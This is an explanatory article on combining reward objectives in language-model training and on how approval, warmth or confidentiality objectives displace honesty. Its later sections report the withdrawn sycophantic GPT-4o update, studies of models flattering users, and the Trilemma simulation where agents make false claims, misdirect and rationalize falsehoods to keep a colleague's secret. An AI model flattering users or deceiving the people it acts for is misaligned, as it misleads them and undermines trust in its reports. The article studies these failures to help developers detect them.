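A developer may find it easier to say how much harm is acceptable than to say how much helpfulness would make up for it. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, an influential early method from Peking University, therefore treated harm as a constraint. They trained a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a cost model $C$ for harm, then looked for the most helpful model whose average cost stayed within a limit:

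$$\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le 0, \qquad J_R = \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)], \quad J_C = \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d$$

The constant $d$ makes the limit stricter or looser. To solve the problem, they used a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as an adjustable price on harm:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big]$$

Training alternates between two updates. One improves the model on the score $R - \lambda C$, and the other raises $\lambda$ if the average cost is over the limit or lowers it if the cost is under. The score is a weighted sum at any moment, but the weight $\lambda$ changes as the model trains.

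A limit only makes sense if the cost scores have a meaningful zero, and scores from an ordinary reward model don't. Dai and colleagues solved this by asking workers to label each response safe or unsafe, in addition to comparing pairs. They trained the cost model to give positive scores to unsafe responses and negative scores to safe ones.

Safe RLHF compared an adjustable weight on the harmfulness penalty with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but with smaller gains than the adjustable weight, as judged by GPT-4. Over three rounds of training, with new attack prompts added along the way, the share of harmful responses from Alpaca-7B, a very weak model by current standards, fell from 53% to 2.5%.

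Later methods enforce the limit differently. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one that replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee, and another, SafeDPO, that replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method applies the trade-off while the model is writing, without changing the model itself. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty.

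A threshold is stricter than an average limit, because it applies to every answer. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a study from the chip company NVIDIA, describe a rule under which an answer earns reward $r_k$ only if another reward $r_l$ reaches a threshold $t$:

$$\tilde r_k = \mathbb{1}[\,r_l \ge t\,]\cdot r_k$$

The first factor is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers recommend this rule when one objective is much easier to learn than the other. In one experiment they trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to solve math problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with one reward for correctness and one for length. The model quickly learned to write short answers, and its accuracy fell at first. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers ran over the limit, but lowering it to 0.25 made a clear difference.

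Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. When the researchers used this rule with their own training method, accuracy on problems from the AIME, a hard American math competition, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%. The share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%, compared with 85.6% before any training.

The equivalent for honesty would be to count approval only when an answer passes an honesty check. The agreeable answer to the business-plan question would then get 0, however much people liked it. The result depends heavily on the check, though, because an answer that barely passes gets full credit for approval. This gives the model a strong incentive to be only as honest as the check requires.

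### Postponing the choice

A developer can also leave the weights open until people use the model. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, a paper first posted in October 2025, gave one shared network a separate output head for each objective. Each head learns from comparisons for its own objective and produces a list $z_i$ of raw scores for every possible next token. When the model writes, it mixes the lists:

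$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_i w_i\, z_i\Big), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

The softmax function turns raw scores into probabilities. Mixing the heads' raw scores before applying it has the same effect as raising each head's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiplying them together and rescaling. One head can therefore make a word very unlikely by giving it a probability close to zero. Suppose the next word can only be "yes" or "no", and each head has a weight of 0.5. If an honesty head gives "yes" a 1% chance and an approval head gives it 90%, the mixed scores give it 23%. Averaging the two probabilities would give 45.5%.

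Separate heads let people change the weights without retraining the model. Shen and colleagues report that adjusting the weights shifted the model smoothly toward the chosen objective in math, human values and tutoring, with limited interference between objectives. But the heads share most of the network, and training minimizes a weighted sum of their losses, so the developer still has to choose some weights in advance. Letting users adjust the weights also lets them reduce the weight on honesty.

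### Compromises that a weighted sum can't reach

Some compromises never score highest under a weighted sum, whatever the weights. One answer dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The answers that no other answer dominates make up the Pareto front. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines the Pareto front the same way for policies, which are whole ways of behaving.

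The table shows four possible replies about another business plan, with invented scores. The last column gives each reply's largest shortfall from a perfect score of 1, so lower is better.

| Reply | Honesty | Approval | Sum, equal weights | Product | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| Softened | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Flattering | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
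| Evasive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.6 |

The softened reply dominates the evasive one, and the other three replies form the Pareto front. With a weight of $w$ on honesty and $1-w$ on approval, the blunt reply scores $0.1+0.9w$, the flattering one scores $1-0.9w$, and the softened one always scores 0.5. For any $w$, the blunt or the flattering reply scores at least 0.55, so the softened reply never scores highest. On a graph of honesty against approval, it lies below the straight line between the other two.

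The product picks the softened reply, and so does a rule that looks at the largest shortfall. The second rule is called Tchebycheff scalarization, after the Russian mathematician. It minimizes

$$\max_m\; w_m\,(z^*_m - r_m),$$

where $z^*_m$ is the ideal score on objective $m$. *Harmony Harness* (2026), a paper on improving the software around AI agents, notes that a weighted sum can miss whole regions of a dented front and that the Tchebycheff rule can find solutions there. A smoothed version, which is easier to use in training, appears in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026):

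$$S = -\mu \log \sum_m \exp\!\left(\frac{w_m\,(z^*_m - r_m)}{\mu}\right)$$

As $\mu$ approaches zero, the largest shortfall decides the ranking. As $\mu$ grows, the ranking approaches that of a weighted sum.

*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested weighted sums and the Tchebycheff rule with 11 sets of weights in a small simulated environment. Weighted sums had trouble finding solutions in the dented parts of the front. The Tchebycheff rule found several of these solutions but missed part of the front.

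Language models complicate this argument because they choose their words partly at random. A model that gives the blunt reply half the time and the flattering reply otherwise averages 0.55 on both objectives, which is better than always giving the softened reply. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that when a policy may act at random, the set of achievable average scores is convex, and weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) made much the same point about mixtures of policies. Even then, a weighted sum does not favor any particular mixture. With equal weights, a model scores 0.55 whether it is always blunt, always flattering or any mixture of the two.

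So this limitation mostly disappears if the developer cares only about averages. But each user gets one reply, and a user who gets the flattering one isn't helped by someone else's blunt one. Requiring a minimum average honesty has the same weakness. Suppose a developer requires average honesty of at least 0.5 and maximizes approval. The best policy for these replies is to flatter five times out of nine and be blunt the other four, for an average honesty of 0.5 and an average approval of 0.6. Requiring honesty of at least 0.5 on each reply would rule out flattery, and the softened reply would have the highest approval of those still allowed.

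How the scores are combined matters only if the objectives conflict. In one of the tests in *Harmony Harness*, a single solution was best on both objectives, so any sensible rule for combining the scores would have selected it.

### When a training step makes an objective worse

A model's average score on one objective can fall while its combined score rises. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a simple test for when this will happen.

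They start with an idealized training step that raises the combined score $s$ but penalizes moving far from the current model. For a given prompt, the best such step multiplies the probability $p(y)$ of each answer by $e^{\eta s(y)}$ and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$p^+(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{\eta s(y)}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\,e^{\eta s(y')}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step. When $\eta$ is small, $e^{\eta s}$ is close to $1+\eta s$, which gives

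$$p^+(y) \approx p(y)\,\big[1 + \eta\,\big(s(y) - \mathbb{E}[s]\big)\big].$$

Answers that score above the model's current average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. To find the effect on objective $m$, multiply both sides by its reward $r_m(y)$ and add up over all answers:

$$\mathbb{E}^+[r_m] - \mathbb{E}[r_m] \;\approx\; \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_m\,(s-\mathbb{E}[s])\big] \;=\; \eta\,\text{Cov}(r_m, s)$$

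This is the covariance law. A small step improves an objective if its reward tends to be high when the combined score is high, and makes it worse if its reward tends to be low then. With many prompts, the average of their covariances decides. For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into one part for each reward:

$$\text{Cov}(r_m, s) = \sum_j w_j\,\text{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$$

Suppose that in the first business-plan example the model gives the frank answer and the agreeable answer half the time each. With only two possible answers, the covariance of honesty with the combined score is the product of the two probabilities, the gap in honesty, and the gap in combined score. With weights of 0.5, that is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times (1-0) \times (0.65-0.45) = 0.05$. The covariance is positive, so training makes the model more honest. A step with $\eta = 1$ raises the share of frank answers from 50% to 55%.

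Now the developer adds a second signal, with a weight of 0.5, that also measures something like approval, such as a prediction of whether the user will come back. The frank answer scores 0.2 on this signal and the agreeable one scores 0.9.

| | Honesty | Approval | Second signal | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Frank answer | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
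| Agreeable answer | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Covariance with honesty | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.175 | 0.05 | −0.0375 |

The agreeable answer now scores 0.90 and the frank answer 0.75, and the covariance of honesty with the combined score has dropped to −0.0375. A step of the same size lowers the share of frank answers from 50% to about 46%, and after twenty steps the share is below 5%. The developer did not lower the weight on honesty, but would have to raise it above 0.65 for the frank answer to score higher again.

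A developer can easily make this mistake because each new signal may look reasonable by itself. For instance, OpenAI added a reward based on users' ratings in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025.

The covariance depends on which answers the model currently gives, so its sign can change during training. A combined score that improves honesty in the first hundred steps may reduce it later.

### Nine methods on the same problems

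Lu and Jiang also compared nine existing ways of combining objectives. Five combine the rewards: fixed equal weights, a Lagrange multiplier, the smoothed Tchebycheff rule, PAMA, and dynamic reward weighting. The other four, MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL, and FAMO, compute a separate update for each objective and then combine the updates.

The objectives for math problems were accuracy, clarity and conciseness, which the study scored with simple rules. An answer was accurate if its final result matched the answer key, clear if it contained numbered steps or words such as "first" and "then", and concise if it was shorter than the average answer so far. The study also covered other tasks, such as coding and summarization, but none of the tasks had honesty as an objective.

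In Lu and Jiang's tests, most methods failed on some models and worked on others. They define cross-objective interference as one objective falling well below its peak while another improves. They trained three small models with each of the nine methods and a tenth of their own, for 30 runs on a set of problems called MATH-500. Nineteen runs showed interference, and the objective that fell was always accuracy. Eighteen of those runs were on two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B, only fixed equal weights caused interference. Switching to GRPO changed little. Interference occurred in 21 of 30 runs, all but one of them on the Qwen2.5 models.

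Larger models varied in the same way. Accuracy fell from 67% to 51% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 51% on Ministral-8B, but rose from 31% to 80% on Qwen3-8B. A training recipe that works on one model may therefore fail on another, even with the same reward.

Lu and Jiang also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on each objective alone to check whether combining them caused the damage. Accuracy is the share of test problems the model got right.

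| Trained on | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.349 | 1,020 |
| Brevity only | 0.000 | 0.153 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.141 | 113 |

Training on accuracy alone gave much better accuracy than training on all three scores, so most of the loss in accuracy came from combining them. The combined run still ended far above the untrained model's 0.020, so a developer who compared only the start and the end would have seen an improvement.

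A summarization task was more relevant to truthfulness because one of its rewards roughly measured faithfulness, by how much of the model's summary appeared in a reference summary. Another reward measured coverage, or how much of the reference appeared in the model's summary. With equal weights, the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, which raised faithfulness from 0.155 to 0.794 and lowered coverage from 0.241 to 0.054. Truthfulness rewards have also made models terse, but here a reward for brevity contributed to the shortening.

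Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER, uses the covariance law to adjust the weights. For each objective, it keeps a running average $\bar c_m$ of the covariance between that objective's reward and the advantage that drives the update. If the average is below a target $c^*_m$, the method raises the objective's weight:

$$u_m \leftarrow u_m + \eta_\lambda \max(0,\; c^*_m - \bar c_m), \qquad w_m = e^{u_m}$$

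Final accuracy on MATH-500 was 0.435 with the highest accuracy target tested, compared with 0.358 with equal weights. The drop from peak to final accuracy also shrank, from 0.149 to 0.101. Answers became longer, which lowered the brevity score from 0.959 to 0.859.

The gain is real, but it is weaker evidence for the usefulness of covariance than it seems. The covariance never reached that target, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step, until accuracy made up 74% of the total weight. A developer could have raised the weight in a similar way with a fixed schedule, which Lu and Jiang didn't test on this task. Targets within the covariance's usual range made no difference. COVER also couldn't stop the collapse in the summarization task, and its results on a 7-billion-parameter model varied widely from run to run.

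The covariance law also did not predict some failures. It worked in a test of following instructions, where the reward for longer answers, a stand-in for helpfulness, had a negative covariance on 42% of prompts and ended slightly below where it started. But accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 0.50 to 0.36 even though its covariance was negative on almost no prompts. Lu and Jiang attribute this to the law describing one small, idealized step, not a long training run. They also suggest that training can stall at answers that satisfy the easy objectives, especially when the model rarely produces the best answer, but checking this directly on modern models would take too much computation.

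A negative covariance for honesty is therefore a good reason to stop and look, but a positive one doesn't guarantee that honesty is safe.

### How normalization changes the weights

GRPO normalizes the combined scores within each group to get the advantages, and this can erase differences that the developer meant to keep.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two answers to a question and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. The answers earn totals of 0 and 1 in one group, and 0 and 2 in a second group. GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1 in both groups, although the better answer earned twice as much reward in the second group.

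Their method, GDPO, normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results:

$$A_m^{(i)} = \frac{r_m^{(i)} - \text{mean}(r_m)}{\text{std}(r_m)}, \qquad A^{(i)} = \sum_m w_m A_m^{(i)}$$

The group {0, 1} now gets advantages of −1 and +1, and the group {0, 2} gets −2 and +2. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts, which keeps their overall size stable without removing the difference between the groups.

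In the NVIDIA experiments, GDPO usually beat GRPO. When the researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B for accuracy and length, GRPO lowered its accuracy on AIME problems from 29.8% to 23.1%, while GDPO lowered it only to 29.4%. GDPO also left 6.5% of answers over the length limit, compared with 10.8% for GRPO. Dropping the division by the standard deviation didn't work. In a test on calling software tools, a model trained that way never learned the required format.

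A later comparison was less favorable to GDPO. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained four coding models on a sum of seven rewards. On average scores across four benchmarks, GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 points of each other for the three smaller models, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead for the largest. Their own method did best at every size. It keeps GRPO's weighted sum but changes the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. The variance of a sum equals the sum of all the covariances between its parts, so a reward with a large spread dominates the standard deviation. The new method replaces the covariances with correlations, which don't depend on scale.

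Spread also affects which objective the model learns. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proposed the same separate normalization as GDPO a few months earlier, for this reason. They proved that if rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between a reward and GRPO's advantage is

$$\text{Corr}(r_m, A) = \frac{\sigma_m}{\sigma_{\text{total}}},$$

where $\sigma_m$ is the reward's standard deviation and $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ is that of the sum. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The second reward almost completely controls the update, even if the developer gave both a weight of 1.

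In their most striking example, they trained a model to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The readability score varied more than the accuracy score, and under GRPO the model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words until it stopped using Japanese altogether. One "translation" was a simple English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability. With separate normalization, the model wrote Japanese, and a judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's in 68.8% of comparisons, compared with 35.6% for GRPO.

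The same thing could happen to an honesty reward as to translation accuracy if most answers in a group get similar honesty scores and very different approval scores. But separate normalization doesn't always help honesty. In the two-answer business-plan example with the original weights, the frank answer scored higher because the gap in honesty (1) was bigger than the gap in approval (0.6). After each reward is normalized, the frank answer gets +1 for honesty and −1 for approval, and the agreeable answer gets the reverse, so the weighted advantages cancel and the model learns nothing from the pair. With the second approval-like signal, the frank answer's advantage is −0.5 and the agreeable one's is +0.5.

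Normalization can also amplify noise. If a grader gives two equally honest answers 0.90 and 0.91, GDPO scales that difference up to the size of the gap between an honest answer and a lie. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, in general, dividing by a small spread in scores makes updates noisier.

Neither order of operations is always right. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to write image captions, proves that adding rewards first discards information about which reward the points came from. Losing this information matters if the weights are rough guesses. But if the weights express exactly what the developer wants, two answers with the same total are equally good, and the software should treat them alike.

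### What to log during training

A developer who watches only the combined score can miss most of these problems. The following records would make them easier to catch:

- The average of each reward before weighting, on prompts that training doesn't use, along with its highest value so far. Comparing only the start and end can hide a large fall from the peak.
- The covariance between each reward and the combined score among answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts, and the share of prompts where it is negative. For GRPO or GDPO, the final advantage should take the place of the combined score, because normalization can change which answers win.
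- The covariance between each pair of rewards. Two signals that nearly always rise and fall together may be counting the same quality twice.
- The standard deviation of each reward within a group, and the share of groups where it is zero or close to it. An honesty reward that rarely varies has little influence under GRPO, and tiny variations may be noise under GDPO.
- The current weights, if a multiplier or controller can change them, and how often each threshold blocks a reward.
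- The length of answers and the share of refusals. Both can change sharply before anyone notices a problem in the average rewards.
- An honesty score from a grader that isn't part of the training signal, since the model may learn to exploit the one that is.
- A regular sample of answers with high combined scores and low honesty scores, for people to read. A single look at the "Japanese" translations would have exposed the problem.
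- Results from a run with the same settings that rewards honesty alone. If honesty falls in that run too, the combination of objectives may not be the cause.

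## How other objectives displace honesty

The covariance law shows that a new reward can make a model less honest even if the weight on honesty stays the same. Something like this may have happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, mostly to change its personality and make it more helpful. For each update, engineers typically tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into one model and evaluated it. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself.

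One of them was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. This was a reasonable idea, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, the company responded by changing the model's system prompt (the standing instructions that come before every conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

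OpenAI knows what it changed, what it tested and how the released model behaved, but it is less certain about the cause. Its "early assessment" is that the changes may have combined to tip the model toward sycophancy. It believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It also saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increases it broadly.

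The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI published no reward weights and didn't say what the primary signal measured. Repeating the training without the thumbs data would test whether the sycophancy disappears, but OpenAI reported no such run in its account.

### Why the tests passed it

The offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. They covered areas such as math, coding, chat performance and personality, but none of the tests used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly dealt with malicious users. The company also had tests for hallucination and deception, but had used them mainly to track progress.

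It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. But the measures in these tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward came from, so a model that had learned to earn thumbs-ups would be expected to do well. The test could show that training had worked as designed, but it was a poor way to find out whether the design was a mistake.

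Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody had explicitly asked them to test for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The company relied on the favorable numbers rather than these impressions, and later called that the wrong decision.

Press reports suggest the warning was clearer than this. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation from November 2025, describes a candidate version known inside the company as HH. Four employees said users preferred HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

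That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy wasn't explicitly flagged. Both could be literally true if the testers raised sycophancy even though the testing plan didn't mention it, but then OpenAI's account makes their concern sound vaguer than it was. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* says that management approved the release to prioritize engagement. It also says that the restored March version had sycophancy issues, in which case the April changes can explain only part of the problem.

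OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also said it would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

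These changes are sensible, but nearly all of them are meant to catch a bad model after training. None of them removes the thumbs data from the reward or limits its weight. Better tests can keep a sycophantic model from reaching the public, but the same reward would push the next candidate toward sycophancy too.

### Why approval competes with truth

People often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, so they can't tell whether the reply is right when they rate it. Someone who asks about a business plan can press thumbs-up months before the business opens. They can still judge right away whether the answer was clear and whether they liked it. The conflict between earning good ratings and being honest is smaller when users can check the answer themselves, for example by running code.

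Paid raters tend to prefer responses that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analyzed the helpfulness comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. It described each pair of responses by 23 features and estimated how each feature affected the rater's choice, holding the others equal. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. The same labels therefore reward both truth and agreement, which conflict when the user is wrong.

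A newer analysis suggests the problem is smaller. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined HH-RLHF, along with Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, using a grader that accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the gap varied between datasets. The largest gaps often appeared where agreement was appropriate. Users who are right should prefer answers that agree with them, but a simple measure of agreement counts that preference as evidence of a taste for flattery.

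Preference data can teach a model to flatter on particular subjects or with particular users, though it doesn't do so everywhere. Even a slight preference for flattery can decide which of several similar answers training reinforces.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026, *Science*) went beyond factual agreement to study what they call social sycophancy, the excessive affirmation of a user's actions, views or self-image. They tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The prompts were 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, some of them deceptive or illegal. A language model judged whether each response endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

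On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers chose only Reddit posts in which the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong, so the human rate for these posts was zero by design. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. When the models took a clear position on potentially harmful actions, they endorsed them 47% of the time.

These results show only that models take the user's side much more often than a crowd does. Siding with a user isn't necessarily dishonest, since a model may have no internal judgment that contradicts what it says. People's ratings of the answers are more useful evidence about the training signal.

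Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either backed them or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a model that did one or the other.

People who got the sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right, by 25% in the live chat and by 43% and 62% in the imagined disputes. They were also less willing to apologize or make amends in other ways, by 10% in the live chat and by 21% and 28% in the imagined disputes. Yet they rated those replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted the model more. In the live chat, they were also 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Participants often described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

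A reward based on these ratings would favor the replies that distorted people's judgment, and asking raters to pick the more honest reply might not help much if they mistake agreement for honesty. But Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model on the ratings, so the study shows an incentive but not its effect on training. It also compared replies that backed people with replies that disapproved, without a neutral condition. People might rate a tactful reply that disagrees with them much more highly than the disapproving replies in this study.

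### Training for warmth

A model can also become less accurate when developers change only its tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) instructed GPT-4o to make 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations sound warmer while preserving their exact meaning and factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from one with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o, on the rewritten responses.

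The researchers tested the models before and after warmth training on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The training raised them by an average of 7.4 percentage points, with task averages ranging from 4.9 points on trivia to 8.6 on medical questions. The larger increases of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract presumably come from particular models and conditions.

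The researchers also added remarks to the questions, such as a statement that the user felt sad or believed a wrong answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| Question | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| No added remark | 7.4 |
| User expresses admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| User expresses an emotion | 8.9 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
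| User states a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| User states a wrong belief and expresses an emotion | 12.1 |

The gap was widest when the user seemed to need comfort or had a mistaken belief to protect. This pattern looks more like the white lies people tell a struggling friend than general forgetting.

Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

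The best control was to train three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning itself wasn't the cause. Telling a model to be warm in its system prompt also reduced accuracy in some cases, though less consistently.

The experiment measured accuracy, not honesty, because it did not first establish what the models believed. But if the models kept their knowledge, as the standard tests suggest, they could probably have answered some of the newly missed questions correctly in a different conversation. A developer could easily miss these errors because the standard tests don't include messages from sad users.

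This training used no reward, and its examples weren't supposed to contain new falsehoods. The researchers suggest that warmth and evasion often go together in human conversation, so training a model on one can bring out the other. Alternatively, earlier training on human preferences may have already taught the models to put harmony ahead of correctness. Either way, checking the training examples for a new objective isn't enough to show that the objective is harmless.

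Chatbot companies typically use more elaborate training than this, which may include rewards for accuracy that would counteract the effect. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies. They leave open whether either method would preserve both qualities.

### Agents with something to hide

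A chatbot that flatters a user gives up honesty for approval. An agent acting for someone may give up honesty for other reasons, such as closing a deal or keeping a secret.

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) describes a simulated company where AI agents assign work on behalf of four employees. Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, have each told a colleague in private that they won't work with Bob because he has harassed them. Their agents can read those messages but have instructions not to reveal anything shared privately. Either Alice or Carol must take a task with Bob, and another agent keeps asking for "the actual obstacle" when someone refuses the task.

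An agent that wants to keep its employee away from Bob can't be honest, keep the secret and get the work assigned all at once unless the other agent concedes. It can still be honest by declining to explain.

Across seven open-weight models, 135 of the 140 agents playing Alice or Carol tried to avoid Bob, and 107 of those deceived the others. Forty-one made false claims, for example that Alice was well prepared for the other task. The other 66 misdirected, presenting a true consideration as though it were the real reason. Most of the 28 that didn't deceive refused to explain. Despite the deception, only 16 of the 70 runs ended with a valid assignment.

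In 20 of the 41 cases where the agent made a false claim, it first acknowledged in its written reasoning that the claim was false. In 18 of these 20, it then explained away its doubt, and in 12 it ended up treating the claim as true. This makes it awkward to define honesty by what an agent believes, because an agent that convinces itself of a falsehood before stating it might count as honest.

The researchers also varied the instruction about confidentiality, which amounts to adding an objective in the prompt. Without the instruction, 71% of the agents revealed the real reason, compared with 29% under an ordinary instruction and 1% under a strong one. But the share that avoided deception also fell, from 38% without the instruction to 20% with the ordinary one and 21% with the strong one. In a test of five models, telling agents never to lie didn't fix this, as about 30% made false claims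 with or without that instruction.

Two closed models made false claims less often, in 4 of 20 agents for Claude Opus 5 and 2 of 20 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol made no deceptive statement in 11 of its 20 agents. But when the researchers gave Alice's agent a ready-made excuse, a meeting that could easily have been moved, GPT-5.6 Sol presented the meeting as a fixed commitment in 8 of 10 runs. Taraz and colleagues used a single scenario and don't claim that their rates apply elsewhere. The excuse experiment supports that caution, because GPT-5.6 Sol deceived more often after one change to the scenario.

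Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, used a much simpler conflict, taken from economics. An advisor sees a true value $\omega$ between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action $a$. Their payoffs are

$$U_{\text{receiver}} = -(a-\omega)^2, \qquad U_{\text{advisor}} = -(a-\omega-b)^2.$$

The receiver wants the action to match the true value, while the advisor wants it to be higher by $b$. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that the advisor can't credibly report exact values to a receiver who knows about this bias. At best, the advisor can say which of a few intervals contains the value. When $b$ is 0.12, there are only two intervals, one below 0.26 and one above it.

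The eight models tested didn't do this. Under ordinary instructions, they typically stated the true value plus the bias, so with a bias of 0.12 they would report 0.50 as 0.62. Their answers were almost the same whether the prompt told them to maximize their own payoff or stressed honest communication.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues scored the messages with a statistical decoder that had learned each model's pattern of exaggeration and could subtract it. A person who took a message of 0.62 at face value would be wrong by the full 0.12. The benchmark therefore measures how much information the messages convey. A message can be very informative and still be false, so the results can't show that honesty survives a conflict of interest.

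Vagueness also wouldn't have paid. Against this decoder, an advisor that reveals the value loses $b^2$, or 0.0144 with a bias of 0.12. Using the two intervals adds the receiver's uncertainty within each one, for a loss of

$$\frac{0.26^3 + 0.74^3}{12} + 0.12^2 \approx 0.0496.$$

A model told to maximize its payoff had no reason to become vaguer, so the lack of a framing effect is weak evidence about situations where concealment increases the payoff. The researchers acknowledge this and plan to test such a situation next.

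Both studies put the conflict in the prompt and tested finished models instead of training their own. The researchers didn't control the mixtures of rewards that the models' developers had used, so the studies can't show which reward, if any, produced the behavior. *Trilemma* does show that models already produce deceptive answers in an ordinary office task. If a developer trained a model on similar tasks with a grader that rewarded getting the preferred assignment, some of the successful attempts might be deceptive, and training would reinforce them. Whether that happens would depend on how often deception worked and whether the grader noticed it.

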